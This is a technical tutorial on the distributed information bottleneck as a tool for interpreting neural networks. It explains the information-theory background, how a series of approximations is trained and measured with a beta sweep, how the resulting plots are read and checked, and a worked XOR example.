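# Breaking a learned relationship into simpler approximations with information bottlenecks on each input

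## What an information bottleneck is, and why each input gets its own

The distributed information bottleneck is a way of training a neural network so that people can study the relationship it has learned. It works for any task that predicts one thing from several inputs, such as a patient's chance of survival from a set of hospital measurements. Each input passes through its own noisy channel before the network can combine it with the others, and training adds a penalty for every bit of information that gets through a channel. As the penalty per bit increases, the network has to predict from less and less information. This produces a series of approximations to the full relationship, from a nearly exact one to one that uses no information from the inputs, and shows how much information each approximation uses from each input.

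A large network can predict well and still be hard to understand, because the effect of one input may depend on the values of dozens of others. Scientists usually approximate other kinds of intricate relationships, starting with a rough version and adding detail in order of importance. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, proposed approximating the relationships that networks find in data in the same way. This requires a measure of how much detail an approximation contains and a rule for choosing which detail to keep, both of which come from information theory.

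### Entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

The unit is the bit, and the number is roughly how many well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die has 3. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

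Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X),$$

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is the same bit after a faulty line has flipped it with probability 0.1. Someone who does not know X is uncertain about Y by 1 bit. Someone who knows X is uncertain only about whether a flip occurred, which is 0.47 bits. So X carries 0.53 bits about Y. If the line flips half of all bits, X carries nothing.

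Mutual information measures dependence of any shape, linear or not. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be its square. The linear correlation between them is zero, but X determines Y, so their mutual information equals the entropy of Y, about 0.92 bits. This matters for neural networks because the functions they learn can have any shape.

### One bottleneck on the whole input

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) presents a way to summarise a signal when only part of it matters. In speech, for example, a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so anyone who cares only about the words can discard most of the recording. The older theory of lossy compression requires a formula for how bad each possible distortion is, and nobody knows the right one for speech. Tishby and colleagues replaced that formula with a second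 variable, Y, which is whatever one wants to know about the signal, X. For a speech recording, Y could be the transcript, which makes the words relevant, or the speaker's identity, which makes the voice relevant.

The method turns X into a message U through a random encoding, and the prediction of Y uses U alone. The best encoding minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, I(U;X) - I(U;Y).$$

The first term penalizes information used about X, and the second rewards information about Y. The bottleneck strength β sets the trade-off between them, so keeping a little more information about X improves the objective only if it adds more than β times as much information about Y.

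When β is close to zero, the loss barely penalizes information, and U retains everything in X that helps to predict Y. As β grows, the less useful information drops out first, until eventually the best message is pure noise. This always happens by β = 1, because U is made from X alone and so cannot hold more information about Y than about X. At β = 1 or above, the loss therefore cannot go below zero, which pure noise already achieves.

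Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, give the exact solution for two fair bits, which makes the whole range visible. Take X and Y to agree 90% of the time. The best message is then X itself, flipped on purpose with some probability q. It carries 1 − h(q) bits about X, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q, and 1 − h(r) bits about Y, where r = 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q is the chance that the message and Y disagree. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the β at which each q is best:

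| β | Flip probability q | Bits used about X | Bits gained about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0.64 and above | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is an approximation of the relationship that uses a known amount of information. The information used falls very unevenly as β rises. Raising β from nearly 0 to 0.42 removes 0.14 bits, and raising it further to 0.64 removes all the rest. It is therefore more natural to label an approximation by the information it uses than by its β.

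Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoding in general. With β placed as above, it is

$$p(u|x) \propto p(u)\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|u)\big]\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero when the two match. The formula therefore sends each value x to messages that imply a similar forecast of Y. Two values of X that lead to the same forecast are encoded the same way, however different they look. As β grows, the exponent shrinks, and values with increasingly different forecasts become hard to tell apart. The bottleneck therefore limits how much information about X gets through and also determines which differences within X are preserved.

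The formula is implicit because p(y|u) depends on the encoding, and solving it iteratively requires the joint distribution of X and Y. Neural versions instead train on samples and replace the two mutual information terms with computable bounds.

Papers differ in which term β multiplies, so its values can't be compared directly between them. Tishby and colleagues put β on the reward, writing the loss as I(U;X) − β I(U;Y). Their β is the reciprocal of the one used above, so β = 0 gives the least detailed message and an infinite β the most detailed. Zaidi and colleagues use both conventions in one tutorial. Their general loss puts β on the information used, but in their solution for Gaussian variables a small β means extreme compression. Murphy and Bassett put β on the information used, so a larger β means a tighter bottleneck.

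### Why one bottleneck does not show where the information came from

This loss has no terms for the separate parts of X. That is a serious defect when the aim is to find out which inputs matter, though not when the aim is a short summary.

*Distributed Information Bottleneck Method for Discrete and Gaussian Sources* (Estella Aguerri and Zaidi, 2017) gives the example of several clinics that each run a different test for the same disease, while a third party has to make the diagnosis. Suppose first that one laboratory holds all the results. Its staff can work out the diagnosis and telephone the third party with "probably yes". The length of the call shows how much information passed, but not which test it came from, because the staff combined the results before calling.

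In a network with a single bottleneck, the layers before the bottleneck receive the complete input and can mix its components in arbitrarily complicated ways without penalty, because the loss applies only to the result. Murphy and Bassett (2024) point out in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* that the compressed result holds relevant information but does not show which components that information came from. When X determines Y exactly, the series of approximations is also useless, since it consists of the right answer with more and more noise added.

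If each clinic has its own telephone line and the clinics cannot confer, every message reports on only one test, and the bill for each line shows how much the diagnosis relied on that test. The equivalent in a network is to place a bottleneck directly after each input component, before any layer that combines them.

### From the CEO problem to a tool for interpretation

Information theorists had studied separate lines of this kind since the 1990s as the CEO problem. A chief executive wants to follow a sequence of facts that she cannot observe. Her agents each get a noisy view of it, and together they can send her only R bits per second. If the agents can meet first, they can pool their observations to average out the noise, and with enough agents the error can be made as small as desired once R exceeds the entropy rate of the facts. Zhang, Berger and Viswanathan, in *The CEO problem*, proved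 that if the agents cannot meet, no finite R brings the error to zero, even with infinitely many agents. Giving each input its own bottleneck means deliberately giving up the advantage of combining the inputs before compressing them.

The exact trade-off depends on how one scores the executive's estimate. *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss* (Courtade and Weissman, 2011) solved the problem for an executive who states probabilities and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. Machine learning uses the same score, called cross-entropy, to train classifiers. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi then showed that compressing several sources separately, so as to keep what they jointly reveal about Y, is the CEO problem with this score. They called it the distributed information bottleneck. Their longer paper, *Distributed Variational Representation Learning*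 (2018), gave a version that can be used to train neural networks. Their theory assumes that the sources are independent once Y is known, as when the errors of one clinic's test are unrelated to those of another's. In 2018 the exact limits without that assumption were still an open problem, although the training procedure doesn't require it.

The purpose of all this work was transmission, and research on that continues. For example, in *Distributed Information Bottleneck Theory for Multi-Modal Task-Aware Semantic Communication*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a distributed bottleneck to decide which kinds of data, such as camera images or radar, a network should send for each task. They report cutting the communication rate by up to 43.6% with no loss in the quality of the results.

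Murphy and Bassett's step in 2022 was to treat the components of a single input as the sources. The columns of a table already sit side by side in one computer, and nobody needs to economise on moving them. The compression serves only as a diagnosis. For an input with components X_1, …, X_N, each component gets a compressed message U_i that depends on X_i and on noise of its own, and a network predicts Y from all the messages together. The loss is

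$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\big[\,I(U_1;X_1) + I(U_2;X_2) + \dots + I(U_N;X_N)\,\big] - I(U;Y).$$

Here U stands for all N messages together. The sum in brackets is the total information used, and the way it is divided among the components is the information allocation. The same β applies to every component, so training shifts information towards the components that improve the prediction most per bit.

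The clinics show how this produces a ranking. Suppose half the patients have the disease, and there are two yes-or-no tests whose errors are independent and equally common in the sick and the healthy. One test is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. By the same calculation as in the table above, a bit about the better test can never yield more than 0.64 bits about the disease, and a bit about the weaker test can never yield more than 0.16. Once β passes 0.16, the best message from the weaker test is noise. Between 0.16 and 0.64 only the better test contributes, and above 0.64 neither does. Sweeping through β therefore ranks the tests without the need to train a separate model for each combination of them.

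The same idea also works on information that moves inside a network. For example, *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) restricts what passes between image patches in a vision transformer.

### Shared information costs more than once

The penalty in the distributed loss is a sum over components, so if two components overlap, it counts the overlap twice when a network uses both.

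The excess has an exact form. Expand each term of the sum as I(U_i;X_i) = H(U_i) − H(U_i|X_i). Because each message has its own independent noise, the information that all the messages together carry about the whole input is I(U;X) = H(U) − Σ H(U_i|X_i). Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\sum_i I(U_i;X_i) - I(U;X) = \sum_i H(U_i) - H(U).$$

The right-hand side is the total correlation of the messages, the amount by which the sum of their separate entropies exceeds their joint entropy. It is zero when the messages are independent and positive otherwise. Independent components always give independent messages. If two fair bits agree 90% of the time and both are passed on exactly, the sum counts 2 bits. The pair contains only 1.47 bits, because the second bit adds just 0.47 to the first. The remaining 0.53 bits are the mutual information between them, which the sum counts twice.

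The distributed loss is therefore the original bottleneck loss, with a separate encoder for each component, plus β times the total correlation. The loss of Estella Aguerri and Zaidi contains a further term, which Murphy and Bassett's leaves out, penalising each message for how poorly it predicts Y on its own. Under Estella Aguerri and Zaidi's assumption of independence given Y, that term exactly cancels the repeated information, so the total rate is the joint information I(U;X). The cancellation reflects the fact that, in real transmission, separate encoders can match the rate of a joint one even when their sources are correlated. Zhou and colleagues point to the classical Slepian–Wolf theorem for this result, and Courtade's statement of the CEO theorem likewise bounds the total rate by the joint information.

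This affects interpretation in two ways. First, the total information used can exceed the entropy of the input. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, put the total with every bottleneck fully open at Σ H(X_i), which is more than the table contains when columns are correlated. Second, the penalty for sending the same information twice affects how information is allocated among columns. If a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the penalty is lowest when the network sends the temperature through one column and nothing through the other, and chance determines which column it uses. The network could do without a column that has no allocation, given the rest, but that column may still be closely related to the outcome. For data of this kind, it is therefore a mistake to read an allocation as a list of causes,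 or even of correlates.

### Limiting information instead of functions

Most models that people can read directly are readable because they limit how inputs combine. A generalised additive model, for example, predicts with a sum f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_N(x_N). Each term is a curve that can have any shape and that a neural network can learn, and plotting it shows that input's whole contribution. However, the effect of one input can never depend on another, so the model cannot represent a drug that does harm only in combination with a second drug. Extensions add a term for each pair of inputs, but with 100 inputs this means up to 4,950 additional plots, and the model still cannot represent interactions among three or more inputs.

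The distributed bottleneck restricts only how much information each component contributes to the combination. The encoder of each component and the network that combines the messages can be as complicated as the data require. These functions are therefore as hard to interpret as those in any other deep network, which Murphy and Bassett list among the method's limitations. While an additive model shows how the prediction changes when one input increases, the bottleneck shows how much information from that input the prediction requires and which of its values the network has to distinguish, but not the formula that combines the inputs.

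## How the range of approximations is trained, measured and checked

Nobody can compute the mutual information terms in the distributed loss exactly for a large network and a finite dataset. Training therefore minimises a substitute that can be evaluated on a few hundred examples at a time. The substitute can be quite inaccurate, so a second calculation estimates how much information each message carries.

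### One training step

For a table with N columns and a yes-or-no outcome, Murphy and Bassett's procedure processes each row as follows.

1. For each column i, a small encoder network takes the value x_i and outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. Each is a short list of numbers (eight in these experiments), and together they define a Gaussian cloud of possible messages, p(u_i|x_i).
2. The program draws noise ε from a standard Gaussian and forms the message u_i = μ_i + σ_i ε.
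3. It joins the N messages end to end and passes them to a second network, which outputs a probability q(y|u) for each possible outcome.
4. It averages the loss over a batch of rows and adjusts all the networks together by gradient descent.

Writing the message as a mean plus scaled noise keeps the randomness outside the networks, so the program can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the loss. That loss is

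$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y|u)\big] + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(u_i|x_i)\,\|\,r(u_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy. The predictive information I(U;Y) is at least H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, so reducing this term raises a guaranteed minimum. The second term is the KL penalty. It compares each cloud with a fixed standard Gaussian r, called the prior, and for Gaussian clouds it has a simple formula, in nats:

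$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d \big(\mu_d^2 + \sigma_d^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_d^2\big),$$

where d runs over the coordinates of the message. The penalty is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. If that holds for all values of a column, they all produce the same cloud and the message is pure noise. To make two values distinguishable, the encoder has to move their clouds apart or narrow them, and either change raises the penalty.

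Encoders that receive a single number have trouble learning functions that change sharply with it. Murphy and Bassett therefore use positional encoding, which replaces each number z with a list of sines, [sin ω₁z, sin ω₂z, …], before it reaches the encoder. For the tables, they used frequencies of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Between z = 0.1 and z = 0.4, sin z changes by 0.29 and sin 8z by 0.78, so the higher-frequency sines make small differences in z easier to detect. The step adds no information about z, and because it comes before the bottleneck, it adds nothing to the information penalty.

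A list of probabilities suits an outcome with a few categories. For a continuous outcome, one option is to replace the cross-entropy with squared error. The loss then no longer trades bits for bits, so β depends on the units of the outcome, and the useful range of β has to be found again for each problem. Another option is to cut the outcome into bins, but the number of bins grows rapidly when the outcome has several dimensions, as a colour does. In their 2022 preprint Murphy and Bassett used a loss called InfoNCE instead. A further network encodes the true outcome as a point v, and the program scores how well it can match each example's messages to the right outcome among the n outcomes in the batch:

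$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(u^{(i)},v^{(i)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(s(u^{(i)},v^{(j)})/\tau\big)}.$$

Here u is a combined encoding of all the messages, s measures how close u and v are, and τ sets how sharply the score falls with distance. The quantity log n − L is a lower bound on the predictive information. This bound cannot exceed log n, because even perfect matching only identifies the right outcome among the n in the batch. With the batches of 2,048 that Murphy and Bassett used for pictures, the bound is at most 11 bits.

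### One run for the whole series

Training a new network for every value of β would be slow. Murphy and Bassett train one network once and raise β as they go, from a value too small to matter up to one at which no message is worth its price. At step t of T,

$$\beta(t) = \beta_{\text{start}}\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{end}}}{\beta_{\text{start}}}\right)^{t/T}.$$

β increases on a logarithmic scale because its proportional changes matter more than its absolute ones. Adding 0.001 doubles β when it is 0.001 but hardly changes it when it is 1. For the tables, β rose from 0.00002 to 2. In a run of 100,000 steps, each tenfold increase takes 20,000 steps, and the whole run on a table of bike rentals took a couple of minutes on one graphics card. The network at each point in the run is one approximation, and the penalties recorded at that point show how much information it uses from each input.

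Starting with a loose bottleneck lets the network learn the full relationship before it has to discard information. Starting with a tight one would be risky when components are informative only in combination, because a little information about one of them would not improve predictions, and the network could continue to transmit none.

The network also needs time to adapt to each new value of β. For a logic circuit, Murphy and Bassett found that the speed of the sweep stopped affecting the decomposition once the sweep lasted about 50,000 steps. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* avoids the issue by training a separate vision transformer at each fixed value of β, so each model has a full training run to adapt. However, each model needs 1,000 passes through the data, so covering many closely spaced values takes a lot of compute.

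### Why the KL penalty overstates the information

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive the gap between the penalty and the information. For any one component,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(u|x)\,\|\,r(u))\big] = I(U;X) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(u)\,\|\,r(u)\big),$$

where p(u) is the overall distribution of messages, averaged over all inputs. The last term measures how far that overall distribution departs from the prior. It tells the second network nothing about x, but the loss charges for it anyway. Since it is never negative, the penalty is an upper bound on the information.

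Suppose a column holds a fair coin flip and the encoder sends heads to a mean of +1 and tails to a mean of −1, both with unit noise. The formula above gives a penalty of ½(1 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0.5 nats for either value, or 0.72 bits. The information follows from a one-dimensional integral,

$$I(U;X) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(1,1)}\big[\log_2(1+e^{-2u})\big] \approx 0.486 \text{ bits}.$$

The other 0.24 bits of the penalty arise because the messages are spread around two centres, +1 and −1, while the prior has one centre at 0.

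The gap is not a constant that one could subtract, as other encodings of the same coin show:

| Means | Standard deviation of the noise | KL penalty (bits) | Information carried (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| ±0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| ±0.95 | 0.32 | 1.66 | 0.99 |

Shrinking the means and the noise by the same factor, as in the second row, removes nearly all of the excess without changing the information available to the second network, so training pushes the encoder in that direction. But when the two values become almost fully distinguishable, the penalty rises to 1.66 bits for a column that contains only 1 bit. An allocation plotted in KL can therefore exceed the component's entropy, and it overstates the information used from a component with well-separated values.

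Murphy and Bassett call the KL penalty a "rather poor estimate" of the mutual information, but good enough for a qualitative picture of how information is allocated across the inputs. Their plots for tabular data and the plots for the vision transformer use KL on the horizontal axis, while their 2024 plots for circuits and glass use estimated information. An approximation at four bits on a KL axis uses at most four bits of information.

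### Estimating the information in a message

Poole and colleagues also provide a way to trap the true value between two bounds. The encoder gives p(u|x) exactly, so the only unknown is the overall distribution p(u), and an average over a batch of K inputs approximates it. For a message u_i made from the input x_i, let A_i be the average of p(u_i|x_j) over all K inputs in the batch, and B_i the average over the other K − 1. Then

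$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(u_i|x_i)}{A_i}\right] \;\le\; I(U;X) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(u_i|x_i)}{B_i}\right].$$

The left side is the InfoNCE lower bound and the right side is the leave-one-out upper bound.

The two bounds differ only in whether the average in the denominator includes x_i, the input that produced the message. Including it makes the message look more typical than it is, which lowers the estimate on average, while leaving it out raises it. As the batch size K grows, a single input matters less and the bounds get closer together. The lower bound still cannot exceed log K, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024.

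With batches of that size, averaged over 8 draws, Murphy and Bassett report bounds about 0.01 bits apart for both the circuit and the glass. They also tested the bounds on artificial encodings of variables with one to six bits of entropy, comparing them with a long simulation. Below about two bits, the bounds were tight on average even for the smallest batches, and at six bits the researchers could still get them within 0.1 bits of each other. Splitting the input into components helps because it keeps the information in each message small.

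The interval of 0.01 bits doesn't include the uncertainty from having only about a thousand examples in the glass validation set. Repeated draws average out the noise in the messages but don't show how the estimate would change with other examples. The interval also applies to only one component, and gaps of that size could add up to one bit over a hundred components.

Recent work on estimating mutual information supports this use of the bounds but gives reasons for caution in other uses. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared several families of estimators on data with known answers and found that none was best in every case. Estimators that train a network to tell real pairs of values from shuffled ones stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but failed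 when it was high. Estimators based on diffusion models did better when it was high but needed the most data. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, point out that such neural estimators have had no accepted test for when they fail. They propose a test that repeats the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, checks whether it drifts, and attaches a confidence interval.

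These problems mostly concern estimators that have to learn the relationship between two variables from samples. The bounds on I(U_i;X_i) don't require this learning, because the encoder supplies the formula. The estimate of the predictive information I(U;Y), however, depends on how well a trained network predicts the outcome, and for continuous outcomes it also has the log n ceiling. A curve that flattens near that ceiling may show only the limit of the estimator. Repeating the estimate on subsets, as Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend, would be an easy addition to both axes of the plots.

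### Reading the plots

The distributed information plane has the total information used on the horizontal axis and the predictive information on the vertical axis. Each approximation is a point, and a sweep traces a curve. At the lower left, the network receives no information about the input and predicts nothing. At the upper right, it receives every component in full, and the predictive information equals all the information that the input holds about the outcome. When the vertical axis shows error instead, the curve falls from left to right. Along a curve of best trade-offs, the slope equals β, because the gain in predictive information from one more bit about the input equals the penalty for using that bit. Where the curve bends upwards, some levels of information are not the best choice at any β.

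The allocation curves, one for each component, share the horizontal axis, and at any point their heights add up to the total information used. In the earlier example of two clinical tests that are right 90% and 70% of the time, the better test's curve climbs to almost exactly 1 bit before the weaker test's curve rises from zero. The predictive information is 0.53 bits when the total is 1 bit, and 0.57 bits when the total is 2 bits. The plot therefore shows the order of the tests and that the second adds very little to the first.

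For a two-valued component, the allocation nearly describes the whole message. For a component with many values it does not, because one bit about the hour of the day could separate day from night or rush hour from the rest. The distinguishability matrix shows which. It has a row and a column for every value of the component, and each entry measures the overlap between two clouds of messages with the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

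$$BC(x,x') = \int \sqrt{p(u|x)\,p(u|x')}\;du.$$

A coefficient of 1 means that the clouds coincide, so the second network cannot respond differently to the two values. At 0 the clouds don't overlap, so the values are fully distinguishable. For two clouds with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the coefficient is exp(−Δ²/8σ²), which gives 0.61 for the coin in the first row of the table. Murphy and Bassett plotted the coefficient itself in 2023, but in 2024 they plotted a distance with the reverse scale, from 0 for indistinguishable values to 1 for fully distinguishable ones.

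One bit about four equally likely values a, b, c and d can take very different forms. These two matrices of coefficients both describe a message that carries one bit:

$$\text{hard: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\text{soft: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0.58&0.58&0.58\\0.58&1&0.58&0.58\\0.58&0.58&1&0.58\\0.58&0.58&0.58&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The hard message specifies only whether the value is in the group {a, b} or {c, d}. The soft message gives the right value 81% of the time and otherwise gives one of the other three at random. Training usually finds something closer to the soft message, with some pairs of values easier to tell apart than others, although people tend to picture a bit as the hard kind. A decision tree cannot express a soft grouping, and turning one into definite categories takes an extra step.

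Murphy and Bassett warn that these matrices are easy to over-interpret. A matrix does not show what the second network does with a difference, so it cannot support a statement such as "changing the season from winter to summer adds 50 rentals". Distinctions deserve particular caution at the end of a sweep where the penalty on information is weak, because training there puts little pressure on the encoder to discard differences that are useless for the prediction. A distinction that remains under a strong penalty is much better evidence that the difference matters.

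### Four ways to check an approximation

A badly trained network can also produce a smooth curve and a plausible ranking, so the results need a comparison with something else.

The easiest comparison is with the loosely restricted end of the same sweep. If an approximation that uses four bits predicts almost as well as the network did with all its bottlenecks open, the discarded information mattered little to that network. This comparison needs no extra work, but it cannot reveal a weakness present throughout the sweep. The loose end can also be a poor reference. In their 2022 work on glass, Murphy and Bassett found that the network with almost open bottlenecks fitted its training examples nearly perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Tightening the bottlenecks closed much of that gap, so an approximation can predict new cases better than the model it is meant to approximate.

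Comparing the bottleneck network with a separately trained model can reveal a weakness in the network as a whole. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, the least restricted models had no penalty on information and still fell about one percentage point short of an ordinary vision transformer. This suggests that the bottlenecks have a small effect even without this penalty. Such comparisons are fair only if the models are tuned with similar effort, and a difference of a point or two may reflect tuning more than the method.

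For small problems, researchers can calculate the right answer. A circuit with ten binary inputs has 1,024 subsets of inputs, and its full truth table shows exactly how much each subset reveals about the output. Murphy and Bassett compared their sweep with all 1,024 subsets. This directly tests how the method allocates information among the inputs, which a comparison of prediction accuracy doesn't do. However, the number of subsets doubles with every added input, and each subset includes or excludes an input entirely, so the comparison can't show whether a partial message is the best one.

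The last check is fidelity, which compares outputs with those of the reference model case by case. Counting how often the two models choose the same answer is the simplest version. A finer one compares the probabilities P and Q that the models assign, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

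The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models' predictions is 0 when their probabilities are identical and 1 bit when they have no overlap. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, both predict "yes", but the divergence is 0.09 bits.

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* makes this comparison for every validation image. On most images, even a transformer with its attention removed gives probabilities close to those of the ordinary one, so high average fidelity can hide large differences on the few images where attention matters. Noise can also make an approximation give different outputs for the same case on two passes, so any measure of its accuracy or fidelity needs to be averaged over several passes.

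### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

Accuracy alone does not show whether two models make the same mistakes. If each is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, they may be wrong on the same ten cases, or on entirely different ones and so disagree on 20.

Models that perform about equally well can still disagree on many cases. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four image networks on each of five medical datasets. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. Just two of the 1,000 models could be statistically distinguished from the best in their group. Yet the share of cases on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. Two copies chosen at random would disagree less often.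 The researchers cite a theoretical result that, for well-calibrated networks, the expected rate of disagreement between two copies is about equal to their error rate.

High fidelity is stronger evidence than equal accuracy that two models use the same inputs, but it is not proof. If a dataset has duplicate Celsius and Fahrenheit columns, one model can use the first and another the second, and their outputs will match unless the two columns contradict each other. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) looked for this in ordinary networks in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 models, changed one source of randomness at a time, and compared the inputs that seemed to drive each prediction when two models gave the same answer. Models with similar accuracy could rely on different inputs, and on tabular data different starting weights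 generally caused the largest disagreements. The scores used to rate the inputs are approximate, so some of this variation may come from the scoring.

An allocation from one sweep therefore describes one relationship that predicts well, and there may be others. Repeating the sweep from different starting weights shows how much of the allocation is stable. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, offer a way to compare what the messages themselves convey, intended for messages of a few bits. If U and V are two networks' messages about the same component X, each with its own noise, then

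$$I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) - I(X;U,V).$$

When the two messages preserve the same distinctions, they share a lot of information, and having both adds little to having one. Two one-bit messages that separate different pairs of values share much less. Measuring the shared information can detect a difference that neither the accuracy nor the size of the allocation would show.

### What training does not guarantee

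Murphy and Bassett state that their variational training is not guaranteed to find the best approximation at each level of information. One reason is that it minimises the KL penalty instead of the information itself. In the coin example, going from 0.49 to 0.99 bits of information raises the penalty by 1.16 bits, more than twice the increase for the first 0.49 bits. This favours partial messages about several components over a complete message about one, even when the complete message would give a better prediction for the same true information. The second network may also fail to use everything in the messages. Finally, each stage of a sweep starts from the network left by the previous stage, so it can keep an allocation of information that was best at a lower penalty weight but no longer is.

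All of these faults lower the curve. Apart from errors in the estimates, a network has achieved each point on the curve, so the best possible trade-off lies on or above it. A sweep can therefore show that four bits are enough for a given accuracy, but not that three are too few.

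## A single XOR gate: several bottlenecks compared with one

The exclusive-or gate, XOR, is about the smallest relationship in which the inputs matter only in combination. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Either bit alone leaves even odds on Y, but together they determine it. The gate is small enough to work out the effect of separate bottlenecks by hand, and the calculation also shows a difficulty with using β to choose among approximations.

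### Half a bit about each input

Send each bit through a channel that flips it with probability p. Each message then carries 1 − h(p) bits about its input, where h is the coin entropy defined earlier. The total information used is therefore

$$T = 2\,[1 - h(p)].$$

To predict Y, the second network takes the XOR of the two messages. Two flips cancel out, so the result is wrong only when exactly one flip occurred, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The messages together therefore give

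$$I(U;Y) = 1 - h\big(2p(1-p)\big).$$

| Flip probability p | Total information used (bits) | Information about Y (bits) | Correct guesses of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 1.72 | 0.76 | 96.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 90.5% |
| 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 80.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 68.0% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

At p = 0.11, the network uses half a bit of information about each input, one bit in total, and predicts Y correctly four times in five. If it uses one bit about X₁ and none about X₂, it has no information about Y and is correct half the time.

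A method that can only include or exclude whole inputs has four options here. Choosing neither input, X₁ alone or X₂ alone scores zero, and choosing both scores 1 bit. If the method adds inputs one at a time and stops when the score no longer improves, it selects neither. Testing the pair solves this problem for two inputs, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly as inputs are added. Partial messages give a signal earlier. For the XOR of three bits, two whole inputs reveal nothing about the output, while two bits of information spread evenly over all three inputs reveal about 0.36 bits.

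No other choice of noise does better than random flips. Mrs. Gerber's Lemma, which *Rényi Bounds on Information Combining* (2020) reviews, gives the minimum uncertainty that remains about the XOR of two bits, given how much remains about each bit. Random flips reach that minimum. Deleting each bit half the time, for example, also uses one bit in total, but both bits remain in only a quarter of cases, so it yields 0.25 bits about Y instead of 0.29. For a fixed total, it is also best to divide the information equally between the inputs. The table therefore gives the exact limit for separate bottlenecks with independent noise, which a trained network can approach but not exceed.

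### The same gate with one bottleneck

With a single bottleneck, the network can compute the XOR first and pass on only the result. This message uses one bit of information about the input and gives one bit about Y, over three times as much as separate bottlenecks give with the same total. It predicts Y perfectly but does not explain the relationship, because it is statistically independent of X₁ and of X₂ taken singly and does not show how they combine.

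Murphy and Bassett mapped both cases in the supplement to their 2024 paper. For separate bottlenecks, they drew 2,500 compression schemes at random, with a two-symbol message for each input. For the single bottleneck, they drew 15,000 schemes with one four-symbol message, and skewed the draw towards sharper encodings because uniform sampling rarely gave messages of more than about one bit. They then trained a network for each case, and both networks closely traced the upper edge of their cloud of points. Since the two inputs are independent, the horizontal axes of the two plots measure the same quantity. The single bottleneck can use every distributed scheme as well as others that separate bottlenecks can't, including those that extract Y directly.

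Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) proved in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that the problem seen with XOR arises whenever the input fully determines a discrete output. A message's information about Y can't exceed H(Y) or its information about X. Suppose the message equals Y with probability α and a fixed symbol otherwise. It then depends on X only through Y, so all the information it carries about X is information about Y. Lowering α from 1 to 0 therefore gives an optimal message at every level of information from H(Y) down to zero, and all of these messages are noisy copies of Y.

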